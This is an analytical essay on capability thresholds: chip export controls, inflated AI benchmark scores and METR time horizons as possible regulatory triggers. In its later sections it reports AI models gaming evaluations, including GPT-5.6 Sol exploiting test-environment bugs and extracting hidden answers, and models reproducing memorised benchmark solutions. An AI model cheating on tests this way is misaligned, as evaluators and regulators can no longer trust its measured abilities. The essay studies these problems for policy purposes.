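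The general rule followed in October and used the same two measures. The first was interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips (apart from memory), with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The second was processing performance, with a threshold of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculated it by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation, using the highest figures the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches the threshold exactly (300 × 16), as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

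A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. The rule was therefore an all-of trigger, which fires only when every measure reaches its threshold. A chip with ten times the processing performance of the A100 and an interconnect of 599 GB/s would not have needed a licence.

According to NVIDIA's published specifications, the A100 has a processing performance of 4,992 and an interconnect of 600 GB/s. The Bureau had set both thresholds close to the A100's figures, so even a small cut to either figure would exempt it. The A800, which NVIDIA offered to Chinese customers from late 2022, was an A100 with its interconnect reduced to 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 with its interconnect reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s. It kept the H100's processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the processing performance threshold.

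In November 2022 NVIDIA said that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control and that nobody could program the chip to exceed it. The second claim mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed. NVIDIA was right on the wording of the rule. A year later, replying to a suggestion that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for new controls, the Bureau wrote that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". That description also fits NVIDIA's approach to the A800.

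The slower links made the A800 and H800 worse for training large models. Developers spread this training over thousands of chips that have to share their results, and slow links leave the processors waiting longer for data. Engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data, and a model small enough to run on one chip hardly uses the links at all. DeepSeek trained V3, whose reported cost was strikingly low, on 2,048 H800s. V3 might have cost even less on H100s, but the slower links did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model.

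### October 2023: density replaces interconnect

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the test after a year. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that it had learned of chips the rule did not cover that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. The passage doesn't name any products, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

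The new version of the rule dropped the interconnect measure (Bureau of Industry and Security press release, 2023). In the rule's reply to one public comment, the Bureau still wrote that it was keeping the measure, but the new thresholds leave it out. Any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which covered both of the chips NVIDIA designed for China. The Bureau also defined processing performance more strictly, because companies had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation".

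The Bureau of Industry and Security then added a second measure, performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a processing performance of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The bureau said it added density "to prevent technical workarounds". It worried that Chinese buyers would order a larger number of smaller chips that together were as powerful as the restricted ones.

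For example, a chip with a processing performance of 4,800 and an area of 810 mm² has a density of 5.93. If its maker splits the design into three chips of 270 mm², each with a processing performance of 1,600, they are all well under 4,800 but still have a density of 5.93, so all three need a licence. Four chips of 1,200 would not need one, because the density limit applies only at a processing performance of 1,600 or more, but the buyer would have to connect more chips to do the same amount of work.

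NVIDIA had not used this workaround. The A800 and H800 were full-sized chips, so the Bureau could cover them just by dropping the interconnect condition. It added the density threshold to try to block the next redesign in advance.

It also created a middle tier for somewhat weaker data-centre chips, which an exporter could sell to China after notifying the Bureau and giving it 25 days to object. A data-centre chip belonged to this tier if its processing performance was between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its processing performance was at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. A company could therefore avoid both the licence and the notification with a chip just under 2,400 in processing performance and just under 3.2 in density.

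### The H20

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has a processing performance of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the threshold, and a density of about 2.9, which is about 9% below its threshold. One chip would not normally be enough to show that designers are aiming just below a threshold, but NVIDIA's purpose here is hardly in doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had developed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's rules.

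This redesign reduced the chip's capabilities far more than the previous one. The H20 has 85% less processing performance than the H100 on a piece of silicon of about the same size. NVIDIA did not cut memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, which neither version of the rule had measured. The H20's is about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. NVIDIA also gave the H20 the H100's full interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s, because the Bureau had stopped counting interconnect.

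Memory bandwidth matters most when people use a model that has already been trained. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all 70 gigabytes and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter. Reading therefore limits the speed, and the H20 could write about 57 tokens a second for a single user, against 48 for the H100.

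The comparison makes the H20 look better than it would in a busy service, which answers many users at once. One pass through the memory can serve all of them, but the chip must repeat the arithmetic for each. In this example, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when about 37 people share the chip, and beyond that the H100 is faster. Training and processing long prompts are also mostly arithmetic. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training but competitive for running models.

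The Bureau explained its 2023 thresholds under a heading about ensuring that the rule covers chips "for AI training", and processing performance was a reasonable proxy for a chip's usefulness in training. Reasoning models then moved a growing share of AI computation from training to use, which also made training compute a weaker guide to a model's ability. A chip's usefulness for AI came to depend more on its memory, which the rule did not measure.

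Chinese customers found the H20 useful. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its total revenue, although it could sell the chip freely for only part of that quarter.

### April 2025: a licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence. According to the company's investor filing (NVIDIA, 2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

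Officials had thus added the measure NVIDIA had preserved and restored the one they had dropped eighteen months earlier. Fast links allow many separate chips to work together as a supercomputer, and Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the concern was about the H20's high-speed connectivity. The restriction also applied to the MI308 from AMD, NVIDIA's main American rival.

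After the change, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had customers for, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. A company that designs a product to fall just under a threshold risks losses like these if the threshold moves.

The requirement did not last in its original form. In late July, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a truce in its trade war with China. A month later some Chinese customers had licences, but Asianet Newsable reported that NVIDIA had still not resumed sales. The chip had not changed between April and July, so the reversal was a matter of trade policy and is poor evidence about how well any measure works.

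### January 2026: the terms for the H200

According to JD Supra, a legal news service, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, not a version made specially for China. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls it six times more powerful than the H20.

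The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which does not mention the fee. A chip still needs a licence, but if its processing performance is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s, the Bureau will judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The presumption of denial is an any-of trigger because it still applies if the chip reaches either limit.

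AMD's specifications put the MI325X's processing performance at about 20,900, less than 1% under the new threshold. NVIDIA had designed a chip to fit under the thresholds in 2023, but this time the Bureau seems to have chosen a threshold that would accommodate the chips the president had already named.

The rule's other conditions would make another chip like the H20 difficult to sell. For each product, the total processing performance a company ships to China may be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its cap would be zero. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule, although the regulatory text it adds does not repeat this condition. A company could still meet the cap by selling a modified chip in both countries, but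 American customers would have to want it.

Exporters must also explain any change to a product's specifications since its launch. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect and memory capacity, though it may test only a sample from each batch. In 2022 the Bureau relied on the manufacturer's brochure instead.

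Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. That would justify raising the thresholds gradually, but it does not obviously justify a jump from the H20 to a chip with more than six times its processing performance. The forum post that makes the comparison with the H20 attributes the change to NVIDIA's "relentless lobbying". If that is right, lobbying for a new rule gained the company more than redesigning its chips ever had. But the effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the fee and the trade negotiations, since all three favored looser limits.

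Even under the new terms, NVIDIA told investors in August 2026 that its forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

### What a second measure changed

| Date | What officials measured | Chip | What NVIDIA cut | What NVIDIA kept | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | processing performance and interconnect (a chip had to reach both) | A800, H800 | interconnect | processing performance | dropped interconnect, added density |
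| October 2023 | processing performance, alone or together with density | H20 | processing performance and density | memory bandwidth, interconnect | required a licence for the H20 |
| April 2025 | memory bandwidth, interconnect or a combination, at the H20's level | H20 | nothing | everything | signalled that sales might resume |
| January 2026 | processing performance and memory bandwidth (a chip must stay under both) | H200 | nothing | everything | current terms |

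The 2022 and 2023 rules each used two measures, and NVIDIA designed chips to fit under both rules, but it had to give up much more processing performance under the second. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its thresholds, so NVIDIA could avoid it by cutting either number. It cut the one that mattered less to its customers, and the resulting chip, the H800, lost no processing performance. Under the 2023 rule, cutting one number was no longer enough, and the H20 lost most of its processing performance. If the purpose was to keep China from training large models, the 2023 rule did much better, though it also left a gap.

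The gap in the rules came from chip properties that the Bureau did not measure at all. Processing units, memory and links are largely separate parts of a chip, so a designer can weaken one and leave the others alone. If the rules had set a limit on each of the three from the start and restricted any chip that exceeded one of them, designers would have had much less room to work around them. Such rules would also have covered many ordinary products, which the Bureau was already trying to avoid in 2023, when it exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a processing performance below 4,800.

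NVIDIA's response was also much larger than the invented example of the developer with a $3m duty would suggest. In that example, only developers whose preferred model size was slightly above the threshold stopped at it. The H100 had more than three times the threshold performance, and NVIDIA still built a version that fit under the limit. It did so partly because exceeding the limit meant losing a market rather than paying a fixed cost, and partly because it could keep selling the H100 everywhere else. By contrast, an AI developer who keeps a model small to avoid a safety law usually has to give up the larger model for all its customers.

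### Where chips differ from models

Chip makers publish specifications because customers want them, and a company that understated its chip's performance to satisfy a regulator would also put off buyers. The Bureau could therefore start from those specifications. AI developers lack a similar incentive to report training compute accurately, because their customers have little reason to ask about it.

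A chip also changes little after it is sold. The A800's interconnect speed could not be turned back up, whereas a developer, or anyone else who obtains a copy, can keep training a model after its release. A laboratory can measure a chip from a batch, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model how many operations went into training it.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security noted credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using such chips in data centres abroad. A customer who rents a chip over the internet never needs to import it, so no choice of performance thresholds will prevent this kind of access. The 2026 rule requires exporters to list any remote users in China and several other countries, but only for chips exported under the rule.

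The Bureau can also act quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. Most of the 2022 controls took effect within two weeks of their announcement, and the 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. The Bureau argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. The European Commission has moved much more slowly on its compute threshold.

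Even a quick revision of an export rule applies only to later sales. The October 2023 rule ended licence-free sales of the H800 to China about seven months after the chip's launch, but the chips already in Chinese data centres stayed there. DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, in December 2024.

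## Public leaderboards and the pressure to score high

A language model's general ability is much harder for buyers to check than a chip's speed, so they rely on public tests and rankings. Three of the best known are Chatbot Arena, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3. No law ties safeguards to any of them, but they show the pressure to score high that would affect a safeguard trigger if a regulator based it on a score that developers also advertise.

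### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website, opened in 2023, where anyone can type a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π_i and assumes that i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

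The method assumes that each score comes from an unbiased sample of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed how a developer can break that assumption by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models, and in early 2025 they sampled the site's contests to identify who owned the unnamed models. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 on a separate image ranking, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the ranking. They began the study after noticing that voters saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals'.

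LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouritism. It says that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity, and that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. For a safeguard trigger, though, the important disagreement is over how many points private testing adds to a model's score.

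Even if all the variants are equally good, luck in the voting will put one of them on top. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 27 about 2.0 and the best of 50 about 2.2. The gain in points therefore depends mostly on how widely the scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures can't both be right, because the gain grows with the number of variants.

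LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar gain from luck alone. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14. LMArena also said this advantage disappears as the published model collects new votes. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

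New votes can't remove a gain that comes from real differences between variants. To see how large these differences might be, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a Cohere model that had both been candidates for release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction and overlapped in both pairs, so these tests provide little evidence about the size of the effect.

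Llama 4 shows a problem with LMArena's view that a developer that finds a higher-scoring variant has simply found a better model. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the Arena, ranking second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the public version later ranked 32nd. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and it fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

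LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid this and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Meta denied training on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. He also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models for years, so he may not have seen this first-hand. None of these accounts shows how much Meta gained by choosing among variants and how much by customising one.

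LMArena initially replied to the researchers that it published scores only for models that developers released. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this misses the point, because a developer can see all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

### Answers the models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real bugs in public software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older set and removed the faulty ones. Developers then routinely quoted their scores on it when launching models.

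The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests rejected correct answers because they required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

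These percentages apply only to the hardest problems. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score much above 84%, however good it was. The best models were already close to that ceiling.

Some models had already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted, and it connected the parameter with a later version of the software. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's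 identification number.

The questioner could see the correct answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks, and staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The audit does not estimate how much memory raised any model's score. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible problems from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, and memory may also have helped on problems it could have solved anyway.

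Pressure to score high may not have caused this contamination, but it may have helped it last, because a developer that filtered the answers out of its training data would have lowered its own score while its rivals kept theirs. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set in which its method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that set for flaws too.

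### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores more for finishing in fewer moves relative to human players. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9%. The same day, the test's creators published that result and a second one, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives as 62.7%.

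The model was the same in both, but the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages what it remembers, was different. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so it can keep using earlier work.

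| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

OpenAI quoted the highest figure in the right-hand column. But all six of Astra's results with the Provider Adapter were between 96.7% and 99.9%, so choosing the highest raised the reported score by about three points at most. Changing the harness raised Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points.

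OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With both problems fixed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the service that includes these settings, but any customer can use them, and they better reflect how people use its models.

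The 99.9% was therefore a real result, though many people compared it with the wrong number. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW also relays Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. Two Stanford researchers called this "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed when they revise one.

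### How researchers tell which gains are real

The usual way to check whether a higher score reflects greater ability is to give the model a different test of the same ability. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one small model that differed only in whether 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not improved their performance on that test.

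LMArena replied that a fixed set of requests and an AI judge do not represent Chatbot Arena, where people vote on new requests. This is only partly convincing, because 7.3% of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. The flat MMLU scores don't show that the training was useless, since a short course of training on conversations is unlikely to teach a model more history or chemistry. A better check would have used conversations from somewhere other than the Arena.

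Broad comparisons are easier to arrange but need the same care. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 on an index of many tests when it came out, which is respectable but well short of second. The ranking does not measure the experimental model. For Astra the evidence is mixed. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index, the same score as the model it replaced. It made up fewer facts but did worse on several kinds of practical work. An average can hide a large gain in one skill, and ARC Prize warns that its games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent the complexity of the real world.

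Testers can also keep their problems private, so that no developer can train on them, or collect new ones after the model is finished. LMArena similarly waits for new votes to reduce the effect of luck, and its style adjustment estimates how much of a score comes from presentation.

Even a narrow gain can matter for a safeguard trigger. A model that has become much better at breaking into computer systems is more dangerous even if its scores on general tests have not changed. Researchers checking such a gain should therefore try the model on other hacking tasks, preferably unfamiliar and realistic ones.

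### What inflated scores would do to a trigger

Suppose a law had required safeguards for any model that scored at least 1,400 on Chatbot Arena. Meta's score of 1,417 would have triggered them too early, which is a safer mistake than triggering them too late. Meta could have correctly replied that the score belonged to a different model from the one it released. OpenAI's o3 is a similar case. OpenAI claimed more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released version, with a changed set of problems. A 20% threshold would have triggered safeguards based on the announced score but not on the released version's score.

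Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lowered scores and memorized answers raised them, by different amounts for different models. A trigger set at 90% would have been very unlikely to fire for a very capable model whose developer had kept the answers out of its training data, but it might have fired for a weaker model that had memorized them.

An audit like OpenAI's would also be a strong defence for a company that wanted to escape a trigger. OpenAI's evidence looks sound, and it had no legal duty at stake in the audit, although it says it tracks these abilities under its own frontier safety framework. A company facing expensive safeguards would have a strong reason to look for faults in the test that triggered them, and in most tests it would find some. The regulator would then have to judge whether the faults mattered, and a numerical trigger was supposed to avoid that kind of argument about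 each model's danger.

Inflated scores trigger safeguards early, but regulators could undo this safety benefit by raising the threshold to correct for inflation. In a hypothetical example, safeguards are required at 50 points on a hacking test, and the regulator learns that most developers gain about 10 points by training on similar problems. It raises the threshold to 60. A developer whose model scores 55 without such training now has no safeguard duties, although its model is more dangerous than one that scores 59 with it.

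Neither ARC-AGI-3 score is inflated, but a trigger at 80% would have fired at 99.9% and not at 62.7%, the score with the standard, minimal harness. That harness is better for comparing developers, but a safeguard has to cover what people can do with a model, and customers can use the features that produced the higher score. Here the pressure to score high helped reveal the model's ability, because it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to find the settings that brought it out. If duties had depended on the result, OpenAI would have had a reason to prefer the standard harness. It could even have advertised 99.9% to customers and reported 62.7% to the regulator, and both figures would have been accurate.

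The American chip rule of 2022 used the highest performance that a chip's maker claimed in a manual or brochure. A trigger for AI models could likewise use the highest score that a developer publishes anywhere, unless the developer shows that the released model can't reach it. This would keep developers from advertising one number and reporting another. But a developer could respond by publishing no scores, and it would lose little by withholding results from tests of dangerous abilities, since few customers ask about them.

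## METR's time horizon as a possible trigger

An outside organisation can run the test for a trigger, so the trigger need not rely on the scores that developers choose to publish. The best-known such measurement is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, estimates for leading AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Lawmakers could easily turn it into a rule, and most people would find "a model that can do three days of a programmer's work" easier to grasp than 10^25 FLOP.

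### From task results to hours

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method and proposes improvements to its statistics. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. It could not get usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI model attempts each task several times on its own, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

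METR fits a curve to the results of each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The parameter α is larger for more capable models, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate on individual tasks of about that length is often far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the work would often be much faster.

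### A headline number, but is it a trigger?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The resulting chart became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian write that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend from Anthropic's internal capability index and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

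AI companies have begun to publish figures in the same form. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

METR's time horizon already informs decisions about risk. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it cited a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was on trend at the time, to support its view that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. But METR used the horizon as evidence, and no particular number of hours triggered a duty.

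Other policies are less closely tied to METR's measure. Anthropic's safety policy has included a checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours, but did not tie it to METR's test. Anthropic also has a "dramatic acceleration" threshold, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR researcher as saying the company seems to have crossed it. That threshold concerns the pace of AI research, so a model's time horizon does not determine whether it has been crossed. OpenAI wants the law to make AI developers track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development, but that requirement would not make any value of those measurements a trigger. This section therefore treats a time-horizon trigger as a hypothetical rule, though lawmakers could easily write one by choosing a number.

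### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

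METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, and if it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes this last figure as nearly seven working weeks. Depending on how METR scores these attempts, the model is either roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, or far ahead of everything METR had measured.

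The estimates are so far apart because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When a model does well on most of the others, the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of results.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 45 are honest successes, 25 are honest failures and 30 involve cheating. The simplest version of METR's curve runs through just the success rates at these two task lengths.

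- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate at 16 hours is 45%, and the curve crosses 50% at about 13 hours.
- If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%, and the curve crosses 50% at about 44 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75%, and the curve does not cross 50% until 256 hours.

The 256-hour figure is sixteen times the length of the longest task in the example, so it comes entirely from extending the curve. For the same reason, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

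None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work, since a customer who wants working software has no use for a stolen answer. But the model might have succeeded honestly on some of those attempts if it had not found a shortcut, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and would also overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when the honest route is too hard.

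The right rule also depends on which danger the safeguards address. Breaking into the test environment is poor evidence that a model can do AI research but much better evidence that it can break into computer systems, so a trigger for hacking safeguards might reasonably count it as a success.

METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

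That was a reasonable judgement, but it would be a weak basis for a trigger. The developer supplied some of the evidence, and anyone who relies on the trend will be slow to recognise a model that breaks it.

### A 24-hour trigger

Suppose a law requires a developer to protect its model against theft and admit outside inspectors once the model's 50% time horizon reaches 24 hours. Nobody has proposed this number. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would meet the threshold under two of the three scoring rules.

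| How the tester treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | does not fire |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | fires |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given | fires |

The law would also have to say which figure in the interval counts. If the trigger used the top of the interval, a 24-hour threshold would be met even under METR's standard rule, which gives a top of 40 hours. If it used the bottom, discarding the cheating attempts would no longer be enough to meet the threshold. A 10-hour threshold would have avoided the problem in this case, since all three estimates are above it, but it would have covered a model that METR considered unremarkable.

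OpenAI would want cheating to count as failure. It could honestly defend this choice because it is METR's existing practice and the only rule that allows comparison with older models. Its marketing staff might like a bigger number, but "over 270 hours, including cheating" would be hard to advertise. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that on the day METR published its results, OpenAI led its announcement with a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another test of programming agents. The score was 88.8, against 88.0 for the company's previous model.

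A regulator that mainly feared missing a dangerous model would want the attempts to count as successes, or at least not as failures. But it would then have to defend imposing duties based on a 270-hour figure that METR itself did not believe.

Competitors would care too, because models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR did not run those tests, and the rates might differ on long programming tasks. But if they carried over, marking cheating as failure would lower the horizons of some developers' models much more than others. A company whose model never cheated would get an accurate horizon and perhaps face the duties, while a rival with an equally capable model that often cheated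 might stay below 24 hours.

The failure rule therefore gives a developer near the threshold slightly less reason to stop its model from cheating. This incentive is probably weak, because customers dislike models that fake their results. The tester's wording of the task may matter more. METR believes its general prompts and the exact instructions for each task both influence how often models cheat. Under the failure rule, vague instructions could lower a model's horizon, and a developer that advises the tester on how to run its model would have no reason to ask for clearer ones.

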